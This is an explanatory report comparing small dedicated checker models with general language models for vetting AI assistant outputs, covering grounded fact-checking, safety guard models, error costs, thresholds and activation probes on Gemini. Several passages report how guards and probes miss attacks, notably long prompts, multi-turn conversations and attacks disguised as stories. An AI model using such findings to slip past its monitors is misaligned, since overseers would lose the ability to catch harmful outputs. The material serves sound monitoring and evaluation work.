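# Small dedicated models or general language models for checking AI outputs: costs and error rates

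## What a checking model does, and why a small one might do it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, write fluent text that is sometimes false or dangerous. Companies that offer such a program to the public therefore often run another model to check its answers. This checking model returns a verdict to the company's software, which then shows the answer, blocks it or passes it to a person. The checker can be a large general-purpose model that is given instructions, or a much smaller model trained only for checking. The small one is usually far cheaper to run. It is harder to say whether it makes more mistakes, partly because most of the published figures come from the people who built the small models.

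### One answer, two checks

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to look up reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, the airline offered such fares, and a customer who had already travelled could still claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew, the airline refused the refund, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02 (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers 2024).

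Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. But an assistant that answers from a company's documents could produce the same reply today, and that reply would need two checks, one against the source and one against a content policy. The linked page supports the statement that reduced fares exist but not the advice about applying afterwards, so the source check should flag the reply. The reply would pass the policy check because it contains no violence, weapons or sexual material. If an assistant accurately repeated bomb-making instructions from a file, its reply would pass the source check but fail the policy check.

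Grounded fact-checking means deciding whether a given document supports a claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker of the same name, defines the task as a function M(D, c), where D is a document and c is a sentence from the AI's answer. The function returns 1 if D supports c and 0 if it does not. When there are several documents, the sentence counts as supported if at least one of them supports it.

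Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test of whether a source P supports a sentence. A person puts "According to P" in front of the sentence and judges whether an ordinary reader would affirm the result. "According to the bereavement page, customers may apply after they have travelled" fails this test.

The test takes more than matching words. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. The source gives only his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. A checker has to work out who "he" is and which moment the reply refers to, then subtract one date from the other. The MiniCheck function is meant for sentences that make sense by themselves, so a reply like this one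 may need rewriting before the check.

### Support is not truth

A grounded check does not test whether the source document is correct. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements are factual and left the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) did the same in *FActScore*, a method for scoring machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, and found difficult cases. In one, the text of a Wikipedia article said a film had won its director "various" debut awards, but a table listed only one. A biography that repeated the text was supported but inaccurate. In another, a biography said the writer Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. The Wikipedia page on *Românul* confirms this, but the page on Arbore does not mention it, so the verdict depends on which page the checker receives.

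Air Canada argued before the tribunal that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot. A grounded checker would not have supplied a reason either, because it simply checks outputs against whatever document it is given.

Checking whether a claim is true takes more steps than checking whether a given source supports it. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a system that plans search queries, retrieves evidence from the web and summarises it before reaching a verdict, and each of those steps can fail. Commercial grounding checks do only the narrower task of comparing an output with a given source. The check in Amazon's cloud service, AWS, requires a reference source and a user query, according to the manual page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations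 in responses*.

### Checking against a policy

The other job is safety classification, which means labelling a prompt or an answer as allowed or not under a written content policy. A model trained for this is called a safety classifier, or guard model. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the Meta model that later guard models followed. The model receives a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, a line stating whether to judge the user's message or the assistant's, and the conversation. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless but the reply counts as criminal planning, which is why the paper treats judging the user's message and judging the assistant's as separate tasks.

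The right label for a reply depends on the policy. Under Meta's sample policy, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources is a violation, even an entirely supportive one. Another company could reasonably write a rule that allows the same reply.

### The two candidates

A general model is a large language model with no special training for checking. The operator writes a prompt that states the task, supplies the document or policy, and sets the form of the verdict, and can change the task by editing that prompt. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a later compact checker, includes a prompt of this kind that was used to generate training data. It instructs the model to "determine if the claim is entailed by the document", give brief reasoning, and finish with YES or NO. An operator may also add a few solved examples, a technique called few-shot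 prompting.

A dedicated checker is a model trained for one checking job, usually with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The computer has to hold them in memory and calculate with them for every piece of text, so models with more parameters are generally slower and more expensive to run. MiniCheck's best version has 770 million parameters, and Llama Guard has about 7 billion. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models available, mainly because it would be easier to use and cheaper to run.

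Developers usually make such a checker by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on general text and training it further on labelled examples of the checking task. Fine-tuning can need surprisingly little data. Meta trained Llama Guard on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by its in-house testers. When Inan and colleagues gave the same task to the underlying Llama 2 model without fine-tuning, it produced malformed output instead of "safe" or "unsafe", and they scored it at zero.

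The candidates overlap somewhat. Llama Guard reads its policy from the prompt, as a general model does, so it can take on a new policy without retraining. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of IBM models with 2 and 8 billion parameters that check both for harm and for whether a source supports the output. Microsoft, by contrast, lists harm filtering and groundedness detection as separate functions in its Azure cloud.

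The argument for a small model is that the task is narrow. In grounded fact-checking, the input already contains the evidence, so the checker does not have to supply facts from memory, and the verdict is a single word. *MiniCheck* reports average accuracy close to that of GPT-4, the large OpenAI model it used for comparison. However, checking some claims takes background knowledge that the document leaves out. Rashkin and colleagues give a source with the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but checking the claim also requires the knowledge that those three films make up the trilogy. Inan and colleagues list limited common-sense knowledge among Llama Guard's weaknesses. How much accuracy a small checker loses therefore depends on how often the items it checks require such knowledge.

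### Where the small checkers came from

Both kinds of small checker grew out of models that predate chat assistants. Grounded fact-checkers descend from entailment models, which researchers trained to decide whether one text follows from another and later used to check machine-written summaries. Safety checkers descend from toxicity classifiers such as Google's Perspective API, built to moderate what people post online. Inan and colleagues criticized these tools for enforcing a fixed policy, not distinguishing a user from an assistant, and running on models too small for the task. Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was therefore larger, and it is small only compared with models such as GPT-4. MiniCheck followed in 2024. Its best version was trained on about 35,000 examples, of which 21,000 came from an existing entailment dataset and 14,000 were made by its developers with the help of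 GPT-4. Small checkers and general models have both improved since. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, put current open guard models at 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained far smaller ones to imitate an 8-billion-parameter guard. GPT-4, the general model in both the Llama Guard and the MiniCheck comparisons, dates from March 2023 and has had several generations of successors.

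### How many checks one answer needs

A single call to a large model costs little, so the choice of checker may hardly matter to a company that checks a few hundred answers a week. But grounded fact-checking multiplies the number of calls. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. They therefore split each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. The three systems they studied averaged roughly 110 to 150 words and 26 to 41 atomic facts per biography. *MiniCheck* multiplies this by five documents per fact, which gives 130 to 205 checks for one short biography, or 130,000 to 205,000 a day for a thousand biographies. Human checking is too expensive at this scale, since Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography.

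The number of checks depends on the design, though. Min and colleagues' automatic checker put the retrieved passages for a fact into one prompt, which brings the number back to 26 to 41. *MiniCheck* found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting sentences into facts, so a checker could also work on whole sentences. The biographies had between 6 and 10 sentences, so checking each one against five documents would take roughly 30 to 50 checks. Longer answers need more checks. GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 facts, or about 305 checks at five documents per fact. Safety classification needs fewer, because a guard model can judge a whole reply in one pass, plus another for the user's message.

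### Reading a checker's mistakes

A checker can flag a good item or let a bad one through, and a table called a confusion matrix keeps the two mistakes apart. Suppose a checker sees 1,000 items, of which 100 are bad (unsupported or unsafe):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good items | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of good items that the checker wrongly flags, which here is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of bad items that it passes, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Many papers give recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate, or 80% in this case. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. Because good items are so much more common than bad ones, more than half of this checker's flags are false alarms, even though it judges nine in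 ten good items correctly.

Most checkers give each item a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. A lower threshold catches more bad items but also raises more false alarms, so each figure above applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

Plain accuracy is a poor summary of such a table. This checker gets 890 items right, or 89%, while a useless one that never flags anything would get 90%. Researchers therefore prefer scores that give the good and the bad class equal weight. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items caught and the share of good items passed:

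½ × (80/100 + 810/900) = 85%

A checker that never flags anything scores 50% on balanced accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, each of which combines precision and recall. The F1 score for a class is twice the number of its items classified correctly, divided by that same figure plus all the mistakes. This gives 160/(160 + 90 + 20), or 0.59, for the bad class and 1,620/(1,620 + 90 + 20), or 0.94, for the good class, so macro-F1 is 0.76. Because it includes precision, macro-F1 changes with the share of bad items, while balanced accuracy does not. Neither score shows which of the two mistakes the checker tends to make.

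Throughout this report, a "positive" is a flagged item. Inan and colleagues use the same convention, with "unsafe" as the positive class. *MiniCheck* labels supported claims 1, so a false positive under its labels is an unsupported claim that the checker passed, which the table above counts as a miss. The choice of convention does not affect balanced accuracy, but it does change precision. The checker in the table has a precision of 47% with flagged items as the positive class, and would have 98% (810 out of 830) with "supported" as the positive class.

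## Working out what errors cost before choosing a checker

Two checkers with the same accuracy can cost a company very different amounts, because a miss and a false alarm seldom do equal damage and good items usually far outnumber bad ones. Before comparing models, an operator needs rough estimates of the cost of each type of mistake and of the prevalence, the share of checked items that are bad.

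### The decision rule

The expected cost of checking one item is the sum of three amounts:

- the price of the check
- prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss
- (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm

Misses happen only on bad items and false alarms only on good ones, so each error rate matters in proportion to the share of items it applies to.

The error part of this sum is standard. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, use it to judge models that predict disease. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, add the price of each query and the cost of waiting for it, but assign the same price to every error. Evaluating a checker requires separate prices for misses and false alarms. Here, the cost of a miss means its extra cost compared with a catch, since caught items also take up someone's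 time.

A small model should replace a large one only if its extra errors cost less than the money it saves. If the small model misses no more bad outputs and wrongly flags no more good ones, it is the better choice.

### A worked example

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, put the cost of about 1,200 fact-checks at $15.30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with their own 8-billion-parameter checker, a difference of about $0.0127 per check.

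Suppose an airline's assistant gives unsupported replies 2% of the time. A false alarm costs $0.50, which is one minute of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. A miss costs $20. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $812.02, so $20 would be about right if one bad reply in forty led to a payment of that size. The 2% rate and both error costs are assumptions.

Each additional percentage point on the false-positive rate then costs 0.98 × 0.01 × $0.50, or $0.0049 per item. Each additional point on the miss rate costs 0.02 × 0.01 × $20, or $0.0040 per item. The small model stops saving money once its false-positive rate is about 2.6 points higher than the large model's, or its miss rate about 3.2 points higher. If it is worse on both, the two costs add up. It still saves money with one extra point on each rate, but not with two.

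At 100,000 replies a day, the small model saves about $1,270. Roughly 2,530 extra false alarms or 63 extra misses would cancel out that saving.

The result depends heavily on the assumed costs:

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Extra false-positive rate that cancels the saving | Extra miss rate that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.50 | 26 points | none |
| $0.50 | $20 | 2.6 points | 3.2 points |
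| $5 | $200 | 0.26 points | 0.32 points |

When errors are cheap, the small model is clearly the better choice. Even if it missed every bad reply and the large model missed none, the misses would cost only $0.01 per item. The large model is not worth running at all in this case, because a GPT-5.2 check costs $0.0128, more than the $0.01 per item that leaving every reply unchecked would cost. When errors are expensive, the small model has to be almost exactly as accurate as the large one. A gap of 0.3 points is hard to detect, because on a test with 1,000 bad items, chance alone moves a miss rate of 10% by about a point in either direction.

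The price and the error costs have to be measured per the same unit, such as a fact or a reply. If the software splits a reply into 30 facts and checks each one, the price gap is $0.38 per reply. With a false-positive rate of 1% per fact, about 26% of entirely correct 30-fact replies receive at least one flag, if the mistakes are independent.

Waiting time can cost more than the check itself. Zellinger and Thomson suggest a waiting cost of $1 per minute for hospital note-taking software. At that rate, three extra seconds cost $0.05, about four times the price gap in the example. For an online shop's search engine, they consider errors cheap, at perhaps $1 each, but each extra tenth of a second expensive, because slow pages drive customers away.

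### Putting a price on an error

The costs of errors are usually the least certain numbers in the calculation. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the amount an organisation would pay to avoid it, and apply this to medical diagnosis. They take $500,000 as the average malpractice payout and assume that a doctor faces one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses. Two thirds of lawsuits involve an actual error, and about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or about 1 in 1,500, so the average error costs $333. This includes only harm that leads to a lawsuit, so the total harm to patients is surely greater.

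An operator can use the same steps for an airline or a bank, multiplying the cost of the bad outcome by the chance that one error leads to it. If that chance is a guess, Zellinger and Thomson advise repeating the comparison with different values, because the best model often stays the same across a wide range.

They also found that, on difficult mathematics questions, models that reason at length before answering were better value once a mistake cost more than a certain amount, which they give as $0.01 in one place and $0.20 in another. They therefore recommend using the most powerful model available, rather than a small one, for meaningful work, since errors will probably cost far more than the model does.

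That recommendation only partly applies to checking. Zellinger and Thomson tested models that answer questions, and the stronger models had much lower error rates. In grounded fact-checking, small and large models may have nearly the same error rates, and then the cost of an error makes little difference to the choice between them, however high it is. A checker can also miss only items that are bad, so if 2% of items are bad, misses that cost $20 each add at most $0.40 to the average cost per item.

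### Setting the threshold

The same costs determine how suspicious a checker should be. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the principle: choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost. For a checker that gives each item a probability of being bad, *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes the resulting threshold as

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

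With costs of $0.50 and $20, the threshold is 0.024, so the airline should flag any reply with more than a 2.4% chance of being unsupported. That is far below the 0.5 that many programs use by default. At the threshold, the airline would accept 40 false alarms to catch one more bad reply.

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the items with a score of 0.1 are bad. If the scores are not calibrated, the operator can try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one whose errors cost least. A comparison of two checkers is fair only after the operator has done this for both, because a good model with an unsuitable threshold may look worse than a weaker one.

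### How many flags are right

False alarms already outnumbered correct flags in the earlier confusion matrix, where 10% of items were bad, and precision falls further as bad items become rarer. If 1% of 100,000 daily items are bad, a checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 bad items and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 good ones. Its precision is about 15%, because 900 of its 5,850 flags are correct.

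Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

At one minute per flag, 5,850 flags take about 98 hours to review. That is the work of 14 people on seven-hour shifts, and about 12 of them would spend the whole day on false alarms. The same checker looks very different at other prevalences:

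| Share of items that are bad | Bad items caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

The last row resembles a test set with equal numbers of good and bad items, so precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in use. Prevalence can also change which checker looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two ways of detecting AI-generated images, a single detector and a combination of several. The combination did better in the paper's main comparison, but at 1% prevalence its precision was only 13%, against 57% for the single detector, because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

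At a given prevalence, a checker's precision depends only on the ratio of its recall to its false-positive rate. In the example the ratio is 90 ÷ 5, or 18, so the checker is 18 times as likely to flag a bad item as a good one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, shows that the ratio must be at least 99 for half of all flags to be right at 1% prevalence. This holds for any classifier, including a human one. A checker with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate of at most about 0.9%.

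Reducing false alarms therefore improves precision much more than catching the last few bad items. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 15% to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate increases it to 27%.

Operators seldom know the exact prevalence of bad requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences instead of a single value, and separately for types of request that are bad at different rates.

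### What happens to a flagged item

How many errors an operator can tolerate depends on what the software does with a flag.

If the checker blocks replies automatically, each false alarm deprives the user of a good reply. Someone who should receive 20 good replies in a day has a 64% chance of losing at least one if the checker's false-positive rate is 5%, and a 2% chance if the rate is 0.1%, assuming its mistakes are independent. Automatic blocking in an ordinary product therefore needs a very low false-positive rate, even if the checker misses more bad replies as a result. Where a single miss could be disastrous, as with instructions for making a bomb, the operator may accept many wrong blocks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes a similar distinction for telephone fraud, where more false alarms can be justified if they prompt a callback before a large transfer than if they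 block routine calls.

Human review makes each false alarm cheaper, because a person can release the reply, but reviewers can read only so many flags. The cost of a false alarm may also rise as flags pile up. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that people who see too many false alarms lose trust in the system and may ignore the true ones. The $0.50 in the worked example assumes that reviewers stay attentive, which is doubtful when 85% of the flags are wrong.

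A warning next to the reply does less harm when it is wrong, since the user can still read the answer. But users get tired of false alarms too, and they have less time than a paid reviewer to find out whether a warning is justified. A warning that points to the doubtful sentence and gives a reason is easier to judge, but many small checkers cannot produce one. Of the five that Si and colleagues compared, three return only a verdict and one gives a partial explanation. The fifth, their own FaithLens, explains each verdict, though writing the explanation makes it slower than a model of similar size that returns only a verdict.

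Measuring an average is the most forgiving use. A company may only want to know what share of its assistant's replies are unsupported, without acting on any single reply. It can then correct the flagged share for the checker's known error rates, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

estimated prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The checker in the example flags 5.85% of items. The correction gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), which is the true 1%.

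This works only if the error rates are accurate. If the company believed the false-positive rate was 4% when it was really 5%, the estimate would be 2.2%, more than double the true figure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a language model checking an automated transaction service caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. With recall that low, if the model flagged 10% of the items, anywhere from 29% to 56% could be bad. On one dataset the model flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct.

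Comparing two versions of an assistant is easier. If the checker's error rates are the same for both versions, its false alarms cancel out, and the difference between the shares it flags is 85% of the true difference. A cheap checker that makes many errors may be good enough for this comparison.

### When neither model is good enough

A checker is useful only if it does better than both flagging everything and flagging nothing. Millard and colleagues apply the same test to medical models, comparing them with treating everyone and treating no one.

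A fairly accurate checker can cost more than it saves when bad items are rare. Suppose that only 0.1% of the airline's replies are unsupported, and that a false alarm still costs $0.50 and a miss $20. Leaving every reply unchecked costs $0.02 per reply. A checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate cuts the cost of misses to $0.002 per reply but adds $0.025 in false alarms, so the airline would be better off without it. At these error rates, the small model pays for itself once more than about 0.14% of replies are unsupported, and the large one once more than about 0.21% are.

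One remedy is to check fewer replies. If the airline checks only replies about refunds, and these are wrong more often than the rest, errors make up a larger share of the checked replies and precision rises. If even a rare miss is unacceptable, a person has to read every reply, or the assistant should not answer such questions. For bereavement fares, it could show the text of the official page instead.

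Some checks do not need a language model. A program can look up whether an order number exists, whether a quoted price matches the price list, or whether a quotation appears word for word in the source. These lookups are fast and cheap to run, and they give the same answer every time. In *HALLMARK*, a study of tools that detect invented citations, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) report that their rule-based lookup tool wrongly flagged 5% of genuine references. The unaided language models that caught as many fakes wrongly flagged at least 15%, but the researchers had developed their tool alongside the test.

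Rules work when the question has an exact answer and the records are complete. A missing record may only mean that the database is out of date. A lookup could not have shown that the chatbot's advice to Moffatt contradicted the linked page, because that required understanding both texts. An operator can use rules for questions with exact answers and a model for the rest.

### Writing down the requirement

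The operator can now set limits before looking at any model. Suppose the airline has ten reviewers who can together read 4,200 flags a day, and it expects 1% to 2% of its 100,000 daily replies to be unsupported.

The airline can set a minimum recall based on the losses it will accept. At 2% prevalence, a checker with 90% recall misses 200 bad replies a day, which cost $4,000 at $20 each. If that is the most the airline will accept, 90% is the minimum recall. The checker then catches 1,800 bad replies a day, which leaves the reviewers time for 2,400 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 2.4% on the 98,000 good replies. With that recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 43% at 2% prevalence and about 27% at 1%.

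Customers wait for the check on every reply, so the airline also sets a time limit. Its reviewers have one minute per flag and need to know where to look. The requirement is then short:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate | at most 2.4% |
| Recall | at least 90%, at the same threshold |
| Latency | verdict within one second |
| Reasons | the unsupported sentence and a short explanation |

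If both the small and the large model meet these limits, the airline should choose the one with the lower expected cost. If only the large one does, its higher price is part of the cost of running the assistant safely. If neither does, the airline has to hire more reviewers, check fewer kinds of reply or accept more misses.

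## The kinds of small checker and how they are trained

The airline requires a verdict within one second and a short explanation with each flag. Whether a small checker can do both depends largely on how it produces its verdict. An encoder reads the text once and outputs a score. A small generative model writes its verdict in words, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. A probe uses the internal calculations of the assistant it checks, so it needs almost no extra computation.

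| Kind | Input | Output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | a document and a claim, or a conversation | one score per label | none |
| Generative checker | the same, usually with instructions or a policy | a verdict in words | only if its developers trained it to write one |
| Probe | the assistant's internal calculations | one score | none |

### Encoders

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. In an encoder, each token's numbers reflect all the tokens before and after it. A small final layer, called a head, turns the result into a score. This takes a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the model's layers, and the encoder writes no text, so its speed depends mainly on its size and the length of the input.

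LeanGuard, a guard model with 395 million parameters, is a simple example of a small checker. Na (2026) trained and released it in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. Its three heads score whether the user's request is harmful, whether the assistant complied, and whether the reply is harmful. MiniCheck, a grounded fact-checker, has three versions, two of which are encoders with 355 million parameters. The third and best version adds a part that can generate text, but it too returns only a score.

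Encoders often have short input windows. LeanGuard achieved good results with 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, but Na points out that most public safety tests are short or have the decisive content near the start. A company's refund policy may be much longer than 400 words, in which case an operator would have to split it into passages or choose an encoder with a longer window.

A bare score also leaves the reviewer to find the error. *MiniCheck* suggests splitting the sentence into facts and checking each one to locate it. This takes two to four times as many checks, and MiniCheck's best version lost 1.4 points of balanced accuracy when it checked facts instead of whole sentences. An operator could limit both the extra checks and the lost accuracy by splitting only the sentences that the checker has already flagged.

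An ordinary encoder has a fixed set of labels, but GLiGuard, a model with 0.3 billion parameters that Fastino Labs released in May 2026, receives its labels as part of the input (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026). The input begins with the name of each task, such as "prompt safety classification", followed by the possible labels, each with a special marker in front of it. The text to be checked comes last. Because every token influences every other, the numbers at each marker reflect how well that label fits the text, and a small network converts them into a score.

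One pass can therefore check whether the prompt is safe, whether the reply is safe, whether the assistant refused, which of 14 kinds of harm are present, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies the user tried. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past an assistant's safety training.

Fixed rules then combine the answers. By default, GLiGuard flags a text if the safety label is "unsafe" or if any harm category applies. Compared with using the safety label alone, this rule caught more bad prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous prompts, raising F1 from 93.4 to 97.7. On a set from OpenAI with more ambiguous prompts, it caused more false alarms and lowered F1 from 73.0 to 69.0.

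In Fastino Labs' comparison with six generative guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters, GLiGuard came close to the best in accuracy. It was also much faster than Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate of them:

| | GLiGuard (0.3 billion) | Larger guard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, five sets of prompts | 87.7 | 89.4 (PolyGuard-Qwen, 7 billion, the best of the six) |
| Average F1, four sets of replies | 82.7 | 84.1 (Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, the best of the six) |
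| Time for a 64-token input | 26 ms | 426 ms (Qwen3Guard, 8 billion) |
| Time for a 1,024-token input | 73 ms | 486 ms (Qwen3Guard, 8 billion) |

GLiGuard has a weakness that its average scores don't show. On the replies in XSTest, a collection designed to expose excessive caution, it scored 74.3, while the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard scored 94.7. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as one of the unsolved problems. An operator whose users often make harmless requests containing such words, such as how to kill a computer process, should test for this before relying on the average.

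### Generative checkers

A generative checker, like a chat assistant, reads the input and then writes its answer one token at a time, running the model again for each token. Llama Guard writes little more than "safe" or "unsafe", while FaithLens writes its reasoning, an explanation and then the verdict.

The length of a checker's answer can affect its speed more than the size of the model does. In speed tests by Zaratiana and colleagues, Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which outputs a single "yes" or "no", took 85 milliseconds to check a 64-token input. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which outputs a structured verdict, took 421 milliseconds. ShieldGemma's time rose to 314 milliseconds with a 1,024-token input, because a large model also takes longer to process its input.

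An operator can still set a threshold when a checker gives its verdict in words. The model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so the operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. The quality of that score varies, as the following experiment showed.

### Does writing out the reasoning help?

Several recent guard models write their reasoning before the verdict because their developers assume this makes the verdict more accurate. The developers usually compared these models with guards that also differed in other ways, such as size or training data. Na ran a more controlled test, using the public training set of one such model, GuardReasoner. The set contains 127,465 examples, each with the correct verdicts and a written chain of reasoning.

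Na fine-tuned a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. One version learned to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. Both versions used the same data and training schedule. On 13 public test sets, averaged over three training runs, the version with reasoning scored an F1 of 81.35 and the version without it scored 81.42.

The same change made a large difference to T5, a smaller model with 220 million parameters, which scored 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without. Na gives this result less weight because T5 may have made mistakes while writing a long answer, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

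The reasoning made no difference to the Llama model, apparently because the verdict was settled before the reasoning was written. Na had a trained reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original on only about 5% of inputs. This is weak evidence on its own, since sound reasoning should also lead to the same verdict each time. But Na also trained a simple classifier on the guard's internal state at the moment of the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the text. The average probability of "harmful" was 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. A reviewer can still use the guard's reasons to find the problem in a reply, but they may not show how the guard reached its verdict.

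LeanGuard, trained on the same examples without the reasoning, scored 82.90. This comparison is less controlled because LeanGuard started from a different, newer base model, so Na concludes only that a small encoder is good enough for these tests.

The gap was much wider at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. If 1% of items are harmful, those rates give a precision of about 31% for LeanGuard and 9% for the reasoning guard. Na attributes the difference to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and leave little room to adjust the threshold. Since the two guards also differ in design, the reasoning may not be the only cause.

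Na estimates that using the encoder cuts computation about a hundredfold, which is probably too high. The estimate assumes that the reasoning guard reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes. Language model software normally stores the earlier calculations, so with a 500-token input and 100 tokens of reasoning, the larger model would do only about four times as much arithmetic as the encoder. The guard still takes much longer, because it has to write its tokens one after another.

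The experiment covers short safety judgements, and the only controlled comparisons used models of 1.24 billion parameters or fewer. A larger guard might gain more from reasoning. Na also expects reasoning to help when a verdict takes several steps, such as applying rules that depend on one another. Grounded fact-checking sometimes takes several steps, as in the example of George Harrison's age, so the result may not apply there.

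### Probes

A probe is a very small classifier that takes an assistant's activations as its input. Activations are the numbers that each of the assistant's layers produces for every token as it reads a request. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The assistant computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model for a verdict.

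Only someone who runs the assistant can read its activations. A company that rents an assistant over the internet usually cannot, so it has to rely on the provider's own probes. It could run a second, open model to obtain activations, but that model would have to process every text in full, which would remove the main advantage of a probe.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary questions about programming and computer security. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested them on much longer prompts, in which a harmful request sat among entire codebases, and on attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as stories. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the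 same prompts by following written instructions.

| | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: very long prompts | Missed: several turns | Missed: disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe chosen by Kramár and colleagues | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

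The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens accounts for only about 0.01% of the average, so it barely changes the result. The chosen probe instead computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

Keeping the highest result risks false alarms on long prompts, because harmless text has many chances to score high. One design that kept the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, while the chosen probe flagged 1.2%. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe directly on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

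Kramár and colleagues combined all the error rates into a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. By this measure, the chosen probe's error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An operator who weights the errors differently might rank them differently. The probe missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash did, which matters more if each miss does serious harm. Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

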